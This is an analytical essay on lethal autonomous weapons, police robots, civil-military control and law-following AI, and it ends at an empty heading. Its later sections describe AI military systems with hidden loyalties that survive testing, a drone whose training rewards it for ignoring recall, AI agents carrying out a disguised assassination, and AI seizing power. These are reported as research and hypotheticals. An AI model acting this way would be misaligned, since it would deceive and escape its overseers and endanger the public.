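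Before development, these officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to non-targets. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want evidence from realistic tests, trained operators, a full legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change "substantially". Depending on how officials interpret that word, drones whose software changes every few weeks could need frequent reviews.

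Four groups of weapons skip the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment
- operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

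The exemption for uncrewed vehicles dates from 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone specialist, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was so broad that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending it. Officials also widened the exemption for bases and crewed platforms that year to cover networked weapons located elsewhere. Breaking Defense interpreted this change to mean that a defensive weapon could keep firing after its remote supervisor lost the connection.

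Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how strict the review is. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, and in 2023 officials declined to discuss individual weapons. In a 2023 critique, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic objected that the directive bans nothing. Officials can approve a weapon that targets people, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive also does not bind the CIA. Its defenders can fairly answer that it makes named officials put their approval on record, which few other states are known to require. But the waiver lets the Pentagon skip the review in wartime, when the pressure to field a weapon is greatest.

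### What the UN experts agreed

On September 4, 2026, after three years and 30 days of formal meetings, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a non-binding set of "elements of an instrument". Paragraph 25 of the group's report gives a shared description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, quotes and analyses it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The description's wording differs in several places from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of December 18, 2025.

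| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology | A combination of weapons and technology "operating together" |
| Test | The system "can identify, select, and engage a target" | The system "is capable of" doing so in a way that results in loss of life |
| Human role | No intervention by a human operator "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |
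| Targets that people set | Setting target parameters does not take a system outside the description | The same, with a separate sentence on a "specific group of targets" |

These changes could widen what counts as part of a weapon. "Functionally integrated" covered only parts that a weapon needs in order to work. In Sari's example, it left out a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the station. "Operating together" is looser and could include sensors and targeting software spread across a network. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the meaning had not changed. Sari doubts this and suggests that states might now have to legally review such components as parts of a weapon.

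The word "capable" also matters. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected versions based on its purpose or main function. The American directive, by contrast, defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to engage. A drone that could choose targets but is required by policy to wait for approval might therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive but still fit the Geneva group's description of a lethal autonomous weapon.

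The rules on use changed too. The December draft prohibited using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", which resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable systems. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft contains the same prohibition. The December draft also required states to restrict these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. The July draft dropped the restriction on targets, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Neither draft kept a ban on targeting people.

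Other provisions became firmer. Under the December text, states "should" conduct legal reviews of new weapons. On the final day, Turkey's delegate listed the legal review paragraph among those that used "must". Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed late proposals from the chair under which only a human could change a system's targets and mission, and people could deactivate it. It also wanted "human" to modify both "judgment" and "control". The chair and Turkey's delegate spoke of "control and human judgment", which leaves some room to argue about who or what exercises the control.

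Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch still judged the result a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Turkey accepted it only on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant human control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. States agree on how to describe the weapons, but much less on what follows from that description. In November, the treaty's review conference agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, after Russia refused the word "negotiate" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

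### A tank formation that scatters

The differences are easier to see in a case that Just Security raised, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. Suppose the scouts saw ten tanks on a road. When the drones arrive, six tanks are under trees, three are in a village, and the crew of the last has climbed out and is running. Tanks from another enemy unit are nearby, and jamming has cut the link to the operator.

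On the widest view of authority, the drones may attack any enemy tank they recognise in the area, including those of the other unit. Arkin's governor, by contrast, would check for an order covering each tank and would probably hold fire in the village if the expected harm to civilians was too high.

Asaro argues that a person has to consider each new attack. The swarm could send back pictures and wait for an answer, but if the link were down, it would have to leave or disarm itself.

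The ICRC would let the drones attack the tanks under the trees, including tanks from the other unit, because a tank is a military objective by nature. Its conditions on area, time, number of attacks and supervision would still apply, and the jammed link might breach the supervision condition. The drones could not attack the tanks in the village if civilians were there, and could not target the running crew at all.

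Under Directive 3000.09, which tanks a swarm may attack depends on what the Pentagon has approved. A swarm fielded as a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the tank formation that the operator selected. If it cannot distinguish those tanks from others, it has to stop or ask the operator. If it may seek out and attack any tank of the same model, it is an autonomous weapon and needs senior review, since none of the exemptions covers such an attack. With approval, it could attack both the selected formation and another unit with the same tanks, subject to the law and its orders.

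The UN experts came close to discussing this exact case in the final week, when the chair proposed adding "specific" to "group of targets". United Nations transcripts list Nigeria among the states that supported the change. The chair explained that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a class of targets from which the system chooses. A swarm that searches for any tank therefore fits the description of a lethal autonomous weapon. The attack is then subject to the conditions on predictable effects, control and human judgment, but it is not forbidden by that description alone.

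Neither the American nor the UN wording settles whether ten scattered tanks still count as the formation. A practical test would be whether anyone kept track of them. If a reconnaissance drone followed each tank from the road to its hiding place, the swarm is attacking the targets a person chose. If the track broke, the swarm can identify a tank but can't tell whether it is one of the original ten. The commander can also settle the question before launch by ordering the drones to attack only within two kilometres and thirty minutes, stay out of the village, and abort if they lose the original tanks.

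### Nuclear launch

Support for leaving decisions to people is widest for nuclear launches. The possible harm is far greater than in other military decisions, and false alarms have happened. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve many more missiles.

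A few strategists disagree. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that faster missiles may leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated response. The usual reply is that missile submarines can survive a first strike, so a president does not have to respond within minutes. The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead, but reportedly kept officers in a bunker to make the final decision.

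The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. Congress then used the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 to adopt a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban, that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision.

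In June 2026, the U.S. Senate Armed Services Committee included a provision in its wider defence bill that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Members of both parties had proposed a ban in 2023. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

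In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima. They did not define control or say how it would be checked.

All these commitments concern the decision to launch. AI could still interpret the satellite data, estimate how many missiles are coming and rank the options on a president's screen. A president with ten minutes to decide would then depend on software much as an officer who approves targets from a list does.

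## Should autonomous systems use force in policing and internal security?

In war, a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy soldier, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets unless they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Police may use deadly force only against someone who is endangering life, and only when milder means would not work. This makes it much harder to justify a machine that decides by itself when to fire, and hardly anyone openly argues for one. Current disputes are about robots and drones that an officer steers, and about lesser powers such as locking a door.

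### The legal test

The main international standard is the United Nations *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990). Officers may use firearms against people to defend themselves or others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life. They may also use them to arrest someone who presents such a danger, or to stop that person's escape. In every case, they may do so only if milder means are insufficient, and they may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable" to protect life. They should normally give a warning first, and must get medical help for anyone they injure. A government cannot suspend the principles by declaring an emergency. If it sends soldiers to a riot, the looser rules of war still do not apply, because a riot is not an armed conflict.

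Many of the principles' key rules are widely regarded as binding law even though the principles are not a treaty, according to Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*. National law can be less strict. American courts, for example, ask whether the force was "objectively reasonable" from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene.

Under this test, someone must judge each person separately, which Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* calls a duty to "individuate" force. The best defence of autonomous weapons in war, that a commander can judge the targets in advance, therefore does not apply. The captain of a warship can describe a lawful target by its speed, height and course, but no such description works for people in a city, where someone holding a gun may be a plain-clothes officer.

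Heyns, who had already called for moratoria on autonomous weapons, made the same comparison in a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly. He wrote that police owe protection to the people they confront, so they have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider each case, including what the person intends. He added that unmanned systems generally cannot capture anyone, which removes the usual alternative to force. He questioned whether autonomous weapons could be lawful in policing at all, even with "less lethal" ammunition. He was also concerned about remotely controlled drones, which he said "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", according to UN News. In a later report on protests, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, he and a fellow UN expert recommended that officers "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

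Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warns that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and that software could mistake their fear for a threat. It also says software is unlikely ever to read people as well as humans do, though AI has improved so quickly that this prediction is risky. A safer objection is that no police force appears to have published tests of such a system in realistic confrontations. The UN Human Rights Committee says states should not use autonomous weapons, in war or peace, unless their use has been shown to respect the right to life.

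Arkin's argument that a robot can hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot also applies to police. But an officer steering a robot remotely can wait just as long to see whether someone is holding a gun or a phone. Heyns drew the opposite lesson from better technology, arguing that police who can control force more precisely have a heavier duty to do so. An officer who steers a robot from half a street away can hardly claim self-defence.

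### Dallas and San Francisco

The best-known police killing by robot used a remote-controlled machine, not an autonomous one. On July 7, 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, then took cover in a college building. After several hours of negotiations failed, police put about a pound of C-4 explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him and detonated the charge. It was apparently the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

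Police chief David Brown said that other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. Johnson was armed, had already killed and was threatening to kill more people, so the decision is fairly easy to defend under American law. It is harder to defend under the UN principles, because police had him cornered and critics asked whether they could have waited or sent the robot in with something less harmful. The main reason for acting at once was the risk to officers, much of which the robot had taken over. People clearly chose the target, the method and the moment.

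San Francisco took up the question six years later because a new California law required police to get approval for their military-style equipment. Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed a line saying robots should not use force against anyone. The police replaced it with wording that allowed deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and the risk outweighed any other option. They said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might use explosives, as Dallas had. On November 29, 2022, the Board of Supervisors approved the policy eight to three. After a week of protest, the board reversed itself, banned deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

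These robots were also remote-controlled, though headlines about "killer robots" suggested they were autonomous. The approved wording was close to the ordinary test for police shootings. Opponents mainly feared that police would kill more readily at a distance, and that an exception for a case like Dallas would spread to routine ones. There is little evidence for or against these fears, since American police have hardly ever used robots this way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the San Francisco ban is too narrow because it covers only deadly force. It wants cities to ban police drones and robots from using pepper spray, rubber bullets and Tasers as well.

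### Drones with irritants and Tasers

Drones with less-lethal weapons are now closer to ordinary use than deadly robots are. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from remotely flown drones on protesting farmers. In the United States, a company called Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in schools in Georgia and Florida for the fall of 2026. Its drones are supposed to distract a gunman, crash into him and spray him with irritants. The company says its own pilots fly them remotely from a control room in Texas.

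A school shooting is probably the hardest case for anyone who opposes autonomous force, because a gunman can kill several people while a pilot is still finding the right corridor. But a drone that attacked whoever held a gun could easily attack a defender, since Florida lets trained school staff carry guns and armed police will also be running in. EFF doubts that drones would work against a school shooter even with a pilot. It notes that the online demonstrations mostly show drones hitting stationary mannequins, and warns that a gunman who shoots at a drone could hit the children behind it.

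Some American politicians want to encourage this kind of drone. In 2023, Representative Troy Nehls, a former sheriff, proposed a federal research programme on non-lethal "deescalation" drones, according to DroneLife. A 2025 bill would create a pilot programme for active-shooter situations (DroneLife, 2025).

Companies have set some of the limits themselves. Axon, which makes the Taser, announced a Taser drone for schools in 2022 but paused the project within days, after most of its ethics board resigned. Skydio, a leading supplier of police drones, once gave the impression that it would stop the military from arming its products, but its chief executive, Adam Bry, said in 2026 that such bans were "ultimately misguided". Bry was talking about the military, but EFF concluded that company ethics now restrain armed police drones more than any law does. That slightly overstates the case, since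 a 2018 federal law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon without the aviation regulator's permission, though it is debatable whether pepper spray counts as one. *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that the two companies agreed a $1.2 billion deal in November 2026. The deal is not known to involve arming the drones.

### Guns at borders and checkpoints

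Fixed guns that guard a line come closest to autonomous force against people. South Korea tested the SGR-A1, a Samsung sentry gun, along its border with North Korea. It could detect a person, demand a password and fire. Reports differ on whether it could ever fire without an operator's approval, and Samsung has said it could not. Another South Korean company, DoDAAM, told the BBC in 2015 that it had designed its Super aEgis II turret to fire automatically, but that every customer had asked for safeguards. An operator has to enter a password before the gun will shoot. As with Anduril's Altius drone, the buyers chose less autonomy than the machine was capable of.

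Israel has had remotely operated guns along the Gaza fence since about 2008. Soldiers in control rooms pick the targets and fire. In 2022 its army installed a smaller system at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. Software helps track the target, and a soldier fires stun grenades, tear gas or sponge-tipped bullets by remote control.

The Korean border is the easier legal case, because the two Koreas never signed a peace treaty and civilians rarely enter the strip between them. Even there, software cannot easily distinguish an attacker from a defector. At a city checkpoint, nearly everyone is a civilian, so the police standard applies to almost every encounter. A gun that fired at anyone who crossed a line would fail that standard even if its sensors never made a mistake, because crossing a line is not a threat to life.

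### Powers short of deadly force

A machine could take over many other police tasks. How far it can safely act alone depends on how much harm an error would do and whether a person could undo the error in time.

Surveillance is already widely automated. TechSpot reported that by February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies had federal waivers that let them automate drone operations. Axon says that agencies using Skydio's system have cut response times to urgent calls by as much as 65 percent, though this is a seller's best figure. It is reasonable to let a drone fly itself to an emergency and film it, if the law limits where it may film and how long police keep the video. The greater danger is how people act on the software's conclusions. In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a high school near Baltimore flagged a student's crisp packet as a possible weapon. The school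 district's safety staff checked the image and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this, and the report still reached the police. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the 16-year-old, so the mistake put him at risk of being shot even though the software had no power to detain anyone.

Warnings are also fairly safe to automate. In 2021 Singapore tested robots that patrolled a public area on their own, looked for offences such as smoking in the wrong place, displayed messages and alerted officers. A mistake by such a robot usually just annoys someone. A warning that precedes force is riskier to automate. A deaf person or someone who speaks another language may not respond to it, so a lack of response can't count as permission to use force.

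A system that detects gunfire and locks the outside doors of a school may save lives, but it could also trap children in a corridor with the gunman or keep them inside during a fire. A machine could reasonably lock people out of a building by itself, provided that staff can quickly release the lock for anyone stranded outside and that people inside can still leave by pushing the door, since locking them in would be detention.

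Detention requires a legal ground, and international law gives people the right to hear why they are being held and to have a court review it. Software can't give a reason that somebody will answer for in court. Automatic passport gates at airports are a good model for limiting a machine's power. If the gate does not recognise a traveller, it stays closed and the traveller goes to an officer. A machine could perhaps hold a gate shut for the minute it takes an officer to arrive, but a person should decide on anything longer. Physical restraint by a robot would be worse, because somebody has to notice if the person being restrained stops breathing.

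Autonomous systems should not use even less-lethal force on their own. Heyns's 2014 report to the United Nations described a German company's system that automatically released tear gas if an intruder ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. Tear gas that is bearable in a yard can be deadly in a closed room, and a Taser can kill a person standing on a wall by causing a fall. Heyns also pointed out that the law requires the minimum force in each case, so calling a weapon "less lethal" does not establish that any force was needed. Amnesty International (2021) says the same about robots that fire rubber bullets or electric darts without human control, and warns that police could use them to suppress protest.

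Force against objects is easier to justify than force against people. An airport could let a system jam a small drone that strays over the runway, because nobody is on board and a collision could kill hundreds of people. Controllers would still have to make sure the drone does not fall on anyone or interfere with other aircraft.

### Soldiers and police who refuse

All of this assumes a government that is trying to obey the law. A separate argument against autonomous force concerns leaders who want to take or keep power illegally. Such leaders need soldiers and police to carry out their orders, and soldiers and police can refuse.

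In a recent example from South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to parliament. Some commanders stalled or ignored orders to drag lawmakers out, and parliament voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it attributed the quick vote to public resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

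People are an unreliable check, though. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and his troops were among the units that fired on civilians in a crackdown that killed at least hundreds of people. In a study of resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when security forces changed sides. Part of that correlation probably exists because soldiers also abandon governments that are already losing.

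A plotter with obedient machines has fewer people to persuade. If a plot needs twenty commanders, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If obedient machines replace all but two of them, it rises to 81 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real commanders watch one another and tend to join the side they expect to win.

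*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could make a coup easier. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone who builds or trains military AI could give it a secret loyalty, which might survive testing and pass to later systems that the AI helps to build. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. The plotters would not need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stood aside.

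Their main safeguards are these:

- Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup.
- Developers should write rules against helping with a coup into their models' instructions and their government contracts.
- Independent teams should test whether models follow those rules, and audit them for secret loyalties.
- Developers should secure their models against tampering, and tell outsiders what the models can do and how they are using their computing power.
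- Several independent bodies should have access to the most capable systems.

The first safeguard is the most practical for armed forces, because it doesn't depend on understanding what goes on inside a model. A state could apply it now by dividing control of its drones among commanders who answer to different institutions, though this would slow coordination in a war. Rules inside the software would slow coordination less, but whoever can update the software can remove them, and the head of government may be both the person the rules are meant to restrain and the person with the most influence over updates.

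One objection is that machines could be a better check than people. A drone with a reliable rule against firing on unarmed crowds would not give in to threats or promises of promotion. Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to follow the law for a similar reason. But such a rule has to define a lawful order just when rival leaders each claim to be the lawful government. It also raises the question of whether a machine should refuse orders at all.

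Others worry more about AI seizing power for itself, and some safeguards against one danger may worsen the other. For example, giving more groups access to powerful systems makes it harder for one group to dominate but gives more people the chance to misuse them. The two dangers can also reinforce each other. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a person who used AI to take over would have to trust it with so much power that a misaligned system could easily keep that power. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about the paper, beginning with how coups work without AI.

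The most practical objection is that today's machines still need many people. Even a small drone strike in Ukraine usually takes a team, and others charge, repair and rearm the drones. Any of them could refuse to help a plot. But when armies automate a step to save labour, they also remove someone who could refuse, even if nobody intends to. Remote control has some of the same effect, because one pilot in a distant room can do work that once took a squad facing the crowd.

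## Do the checks on human soldiers work on machines?

An army needs its soldiers to use violence when it tells them to and at no other time. To ensure this, it relies on training, discipline, military courts and the influence of other soldiers. Nearly all of these methods depend on the weapon being held by a person with something to lose. Engineers can replace some of them in a machine and improve on a few, but they have no substitute for punishment and only a disputed one for conscience.

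### What restrains a soldier

Recruits repeat drills until they can load, aim and cease fire on command almost without thinking. They also learn the basic law of war, such as the rule against shooting prisoners. Orders then narrow what they may do on a particular day. A checkpoint guard might have orders to signal to an approaching car, then fire a warning shot, and shoot at the driver only if the car keeps coming.

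Military discipline enforces orders. Commanders can punish minor offences themselves, with extra duties or lost pay, and send serious ones to a court-martial, a military criminal court. An American soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful order risks up to five years in prison, and in wartime the maximum penalty is death.

Much of the daily restraint on soldiers comes from their comrades. Soldiers fight partly for the people next to them, and one who starts beating a prisoner may stop because a friend pulls him away. Loyalty to comrades can also hide crimes. In 2020 an Australian inquiry led by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, found credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. Some patrol commanders had told junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, and a culture of secrecy kept this from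 senior officers for years.

A soldier's conscience sometimes works as a check when the others have failed. In March 1968 American troops killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. A few men in the company refused to shoot. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of fleeing villagers and told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked.

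Soldiers must obey lawful orders and may normally assume that an order is lawful, but they must refuse one that is "manifestly" unlawful, meaning that a person of ordinary sense would recognise it as criminal. Someone who carries out such an order cannot use the order as a defence. Under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful.

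The checks on human soldiers have worked unevenly, and any fair comparison with machines has to start from that record. Much can depend on individuals. In October 1956, an Israeli border police commander ordered his platoons to shoot anyone outdoors after a new curfew, though many Arab villagers were still at work and had not heard of it. The platoon at Kafr Qasim killed nearly 50 people on their way home, while in most neighbouring villages, officers with the same order let latecomers through. The court that convicted several of the killers wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it, but all the convicted men were free by 1960. Only one man, Lieutenant William Calley, was convicted over My Lai, and he served only about three years, mostly under house arrest.

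### Feaver's model of obedience

The basic problem of civilian control is how to have a military strong enough to do what civilians ask and obedient enough to do only that, as the Duke political scientist Peter Feaver put it in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996). Samuel Huntington's older answer was to let professional officers run military affairs, which he thought would keep them out of politics. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* recounts Feaver's objection that American civilians never really adopted this hands-off approach during the Cold War.

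Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian control as a principal-agent problem. The elected government (the principal) relies on the military (the agent) but cannot fully watch what it does. The military "works" when it does what the government wants and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences. A general who dislikes a planned operation can shirk by exaggerating its cost, leaking it to a newspaper or carrying it out slowly.

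Obedience in this model depends on whether the military expects civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Monitoring takes time, money and goodwill, and governments monitor less closely when it takes more of them. They may also catch misbehaviour and not punish it. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare two American cases in which they see little doubt that officers were insubordinate. President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War, but Colin Powell kept his post after he helped to defeat President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly.

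The same logic applies further down the chain of command, and a simplified version fits on one line. A soldier obeys when

p × S > G

where p is the chance that superiors detect disobedience, S is the punishment that follows, and G is what the soldier gains by disobeying.

Suppose a private has orders to patrol a ten-kilometre route at night but would rather sleep in a barn. He would gain 20 points in rest and safety by skipping the patrol, and lose 100 if he were punished. If his superiors have a 10 percent chance of finding out, the expected punishment is 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, which is less than 20, so he sleeps in the barn. If they give him a GPS tracker that raises the chance to 50 percent, the expected punishment is 50 points and he walks the route. He also walks it if they leave the chance at 10 percent and triple the punishment, because the expected punishment is then 30 points.

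Many soldiers would walk the route without a tracker, because they would feel ashamed or because their friends are relying on them. A term C for comrades and conscience covers this:

p × S + C > G

With C at 15 points, the private without a tracker compares 10 + 15 = 25 with 20, and goes on patrol. C probably matters a great deal. According to *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (Feaver and Kohn, 2021), most generals and admirals support civilian control but have thought little about how it works. They would presumably have thought about it more if they calculated the odds of punishment every day.

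### With the punishment set to zero

For a machine, S is zero, because nobody can jail it or cut its pay, and it does not fear being scrapped. This makes p × S zero, however high the chance of detection. C is also zero, because a machine has no friends in the unit and feels no shame. The condition becomes 0 > G, which means that a machine obeys only if its developers have made disobedience score worse than obedience.

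Suppose developers train a drone in simulation by awarding points for every vehicle it destroys. If they forget to deduct points for ignoring a recall signal, the software may learn to keep attacking vehicles after the signal, since that earns more points. Threats of punishment can't correct this in the field. The developers have to change the scoring and retrain the software, or add a separate device that disarms the weapon on recall.

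Deducting points in training changes the software before anyone uses it. It resembles punishment, but the threat of a court-martial works on a soldier who is already in the field and tempted to break the rules.

Simple weapons hardly fit the model. A Phalanx gun has no aims that could conflict with its crew's, so if it fires at the wrong thing, the cause is a fault or a bad setting. The model better fits AI agents that plan their own steps, because an agent may find a way to reach its goal that its users would have forbidden.

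Detection still matters for machines because it lets people find and fix faults. Courts can also punish the people who build, buy or command the machine, for example through command responsibility. The punishment in the formula is then the punishment those people face.

Setting everything else to zero also has an advantage. The private wanted to skip his patrol because he was tired and afraid, and a patrol robot is neither. If its developers design it well, it will cover the route every night without a sergeant. The danger is that it would carry out an order like the one at Kafr Qasim just as reliably.

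### Comparing the checks one by one

| Check on a soldier | Nearest equivalent for a machine | Main weakness of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training data, programming and tests | Behaviour may change in conditions that nobody tested |
| Orders | Settings for target, area, time and force | The machine applies a mistaken setting exactly |
| Discipline and courts-martial | Repair, retraining or withdrawal | These fix a fault but deter nothing |
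| Comrades | Other machines or programs that cross-check | Copies of the same software share its faults |
| Conscience | Built-in prohibitions | Whoever controls the software can remove them |
| Duty to disobey | Software that refuses certain orders | People disagree about when it should refuse |

Machines are much easier to investigate than soldiers. A drone can log what its sensors picked up, which settings were active and when it fired, while soldiers may forget, lie or protect their friends. Investigators can also rerun the same software on the recorded data to see whether it repeats the mistake. They can then change one detail at a time until they find the cause, which is impossible with a person. However, the log may show that a neural network classed a tractor as a tank with 94 percent confidence without showing why.

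Easy monitoring has a mixed effect on human commanders. *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* (Coletta and Feaver, 2006) predicted that officers who saw their autonomy disappearing would bargain harder with the president over the resources for an operation. A drone does not bargain over monitoring, but its makers and the officers who use it might resist, because the logs record their mistakes as well as the drone's.

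Somebody also has to keep the logs and read them. The Australian Army article on The Cove proposes that, after every strike that AI recommended, units record the model's name, its confidence score, how people verified the target and any doubts about the training data. The article also calls for a rule on when to repeat the legal review of targeting software after a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. Australia's policy commits it to a review when it acquires the software. Adding a rule for later changes would be sensible, since an update can change a machine's behaviour much faster than service changes a soldier's.

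An army can withdraw every machine of a faulty model at once, much as air forces ground a type of aircraft after a crash. Once engineers have a fix, they can copy it to all the machines, possibly within hours, while retraining a thousand soldiers takes far longer. But an army under attack may be unable to ground the drones that protect it, so it may have to keep using software it knows is faulty.

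Identical copies of a program fail together. Suppose that each of 1,000 human guards has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a returning patrol for an attack on a given night. If their mistakes are independent, about ten guards get it wrong each night. Now replace them with 1,000 copies of a program that makes the same mistake in a certain kind of fog, which covers the whole front one night in a hundred. The average is still ten mistakes a night, but they all happen on the foggy night, when all 1,000 copies fire. These numbers are invented, and real conditions vary from place to place, but an enemy who discovered the flaw could try to create the fog.

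Exact obedience causes another kind of accident. In December 2001 an American air controller in Afghanistan reportedly changed the battery in his GPS device, which reset to his own position. He passed on those coordinates, and a satellite-guided bomb sent to them killed three American soldiers and several Afghan allies. A pilot who could see the target might have noticed friendly troops there. Soldiers routinely catch mistakes like this because they know what the commander is trying to achieve, and software needs some of that understanding to question an odd instruction.

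Differences between people saved lives at Kafr Qasim. Several officers received the same criminal order, and most of them found a way not to kill anyone. Copies of one program would all have fired or all have held fire, depending on a decision somebody made long before, when writing or training the software.

### A proposal for law-following AI

Since soldiers have a duty to refuse some orders, one idea is to build machines that refuse them too. Arkin's ethical governor was an early version, with a fixed list of prohibitions. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the Fordham Law Review, is the fullest recent proposal. It mainly concerns future AI agents that could do anything a person can do at a computer. Governments might let such agents operate military drones or even give commands to soldiers.

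O'Keefe and his co-authors contrast two kinds of loyal agent. A law-following AI serves its user but refuses to break certain laws. An "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would probably get its user into trouble, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. They compare it to the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of its consequences for him. Unlike the bad man, a henchman has no personal liability to fear, and it will not testify against its boss in return for a shorter sentence.

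In one scenario, set in 2032, an American president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, copying the coding style of foreign hackers to hide who did it. Human soldiers would have a duty to disobey that order even though it came from the commander in chief, and some might also reveal it. People worry about coups with obedient machines for the same reason.

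O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points out that Spanish law already recognises some entities that lack legal personality. For sensitive government work, O'Keefe and colleagues favour requiring officials to show that an agent follows the law before using it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, says officials must show that the agent does so even when someone instructs it to break the law.

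They would rely on language models' ability to read statutes and court decisions directly, rather than program in a fixed list of rules. The agent would not have to follow every law, because murder and constitutional limits matter far more than jaywalking. It might also sometimes take an action whose legality is uncertain. Many details are still undecided. A workshop on the idea produced *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a collection by 32 contributors.

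The proposal fits office work better than weapons. An agent ordered to forge a document or wiretap a judge may be able to recognise the crime from the order itself, but whether an order to strike a building is lawful depends on who is inside and what they are doing. The small recognition programs in many of today's drones cannot read orders at all, so for now refusal is realistic mainly for software that plans operations or proposes targets.

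### What AI developers tell their models

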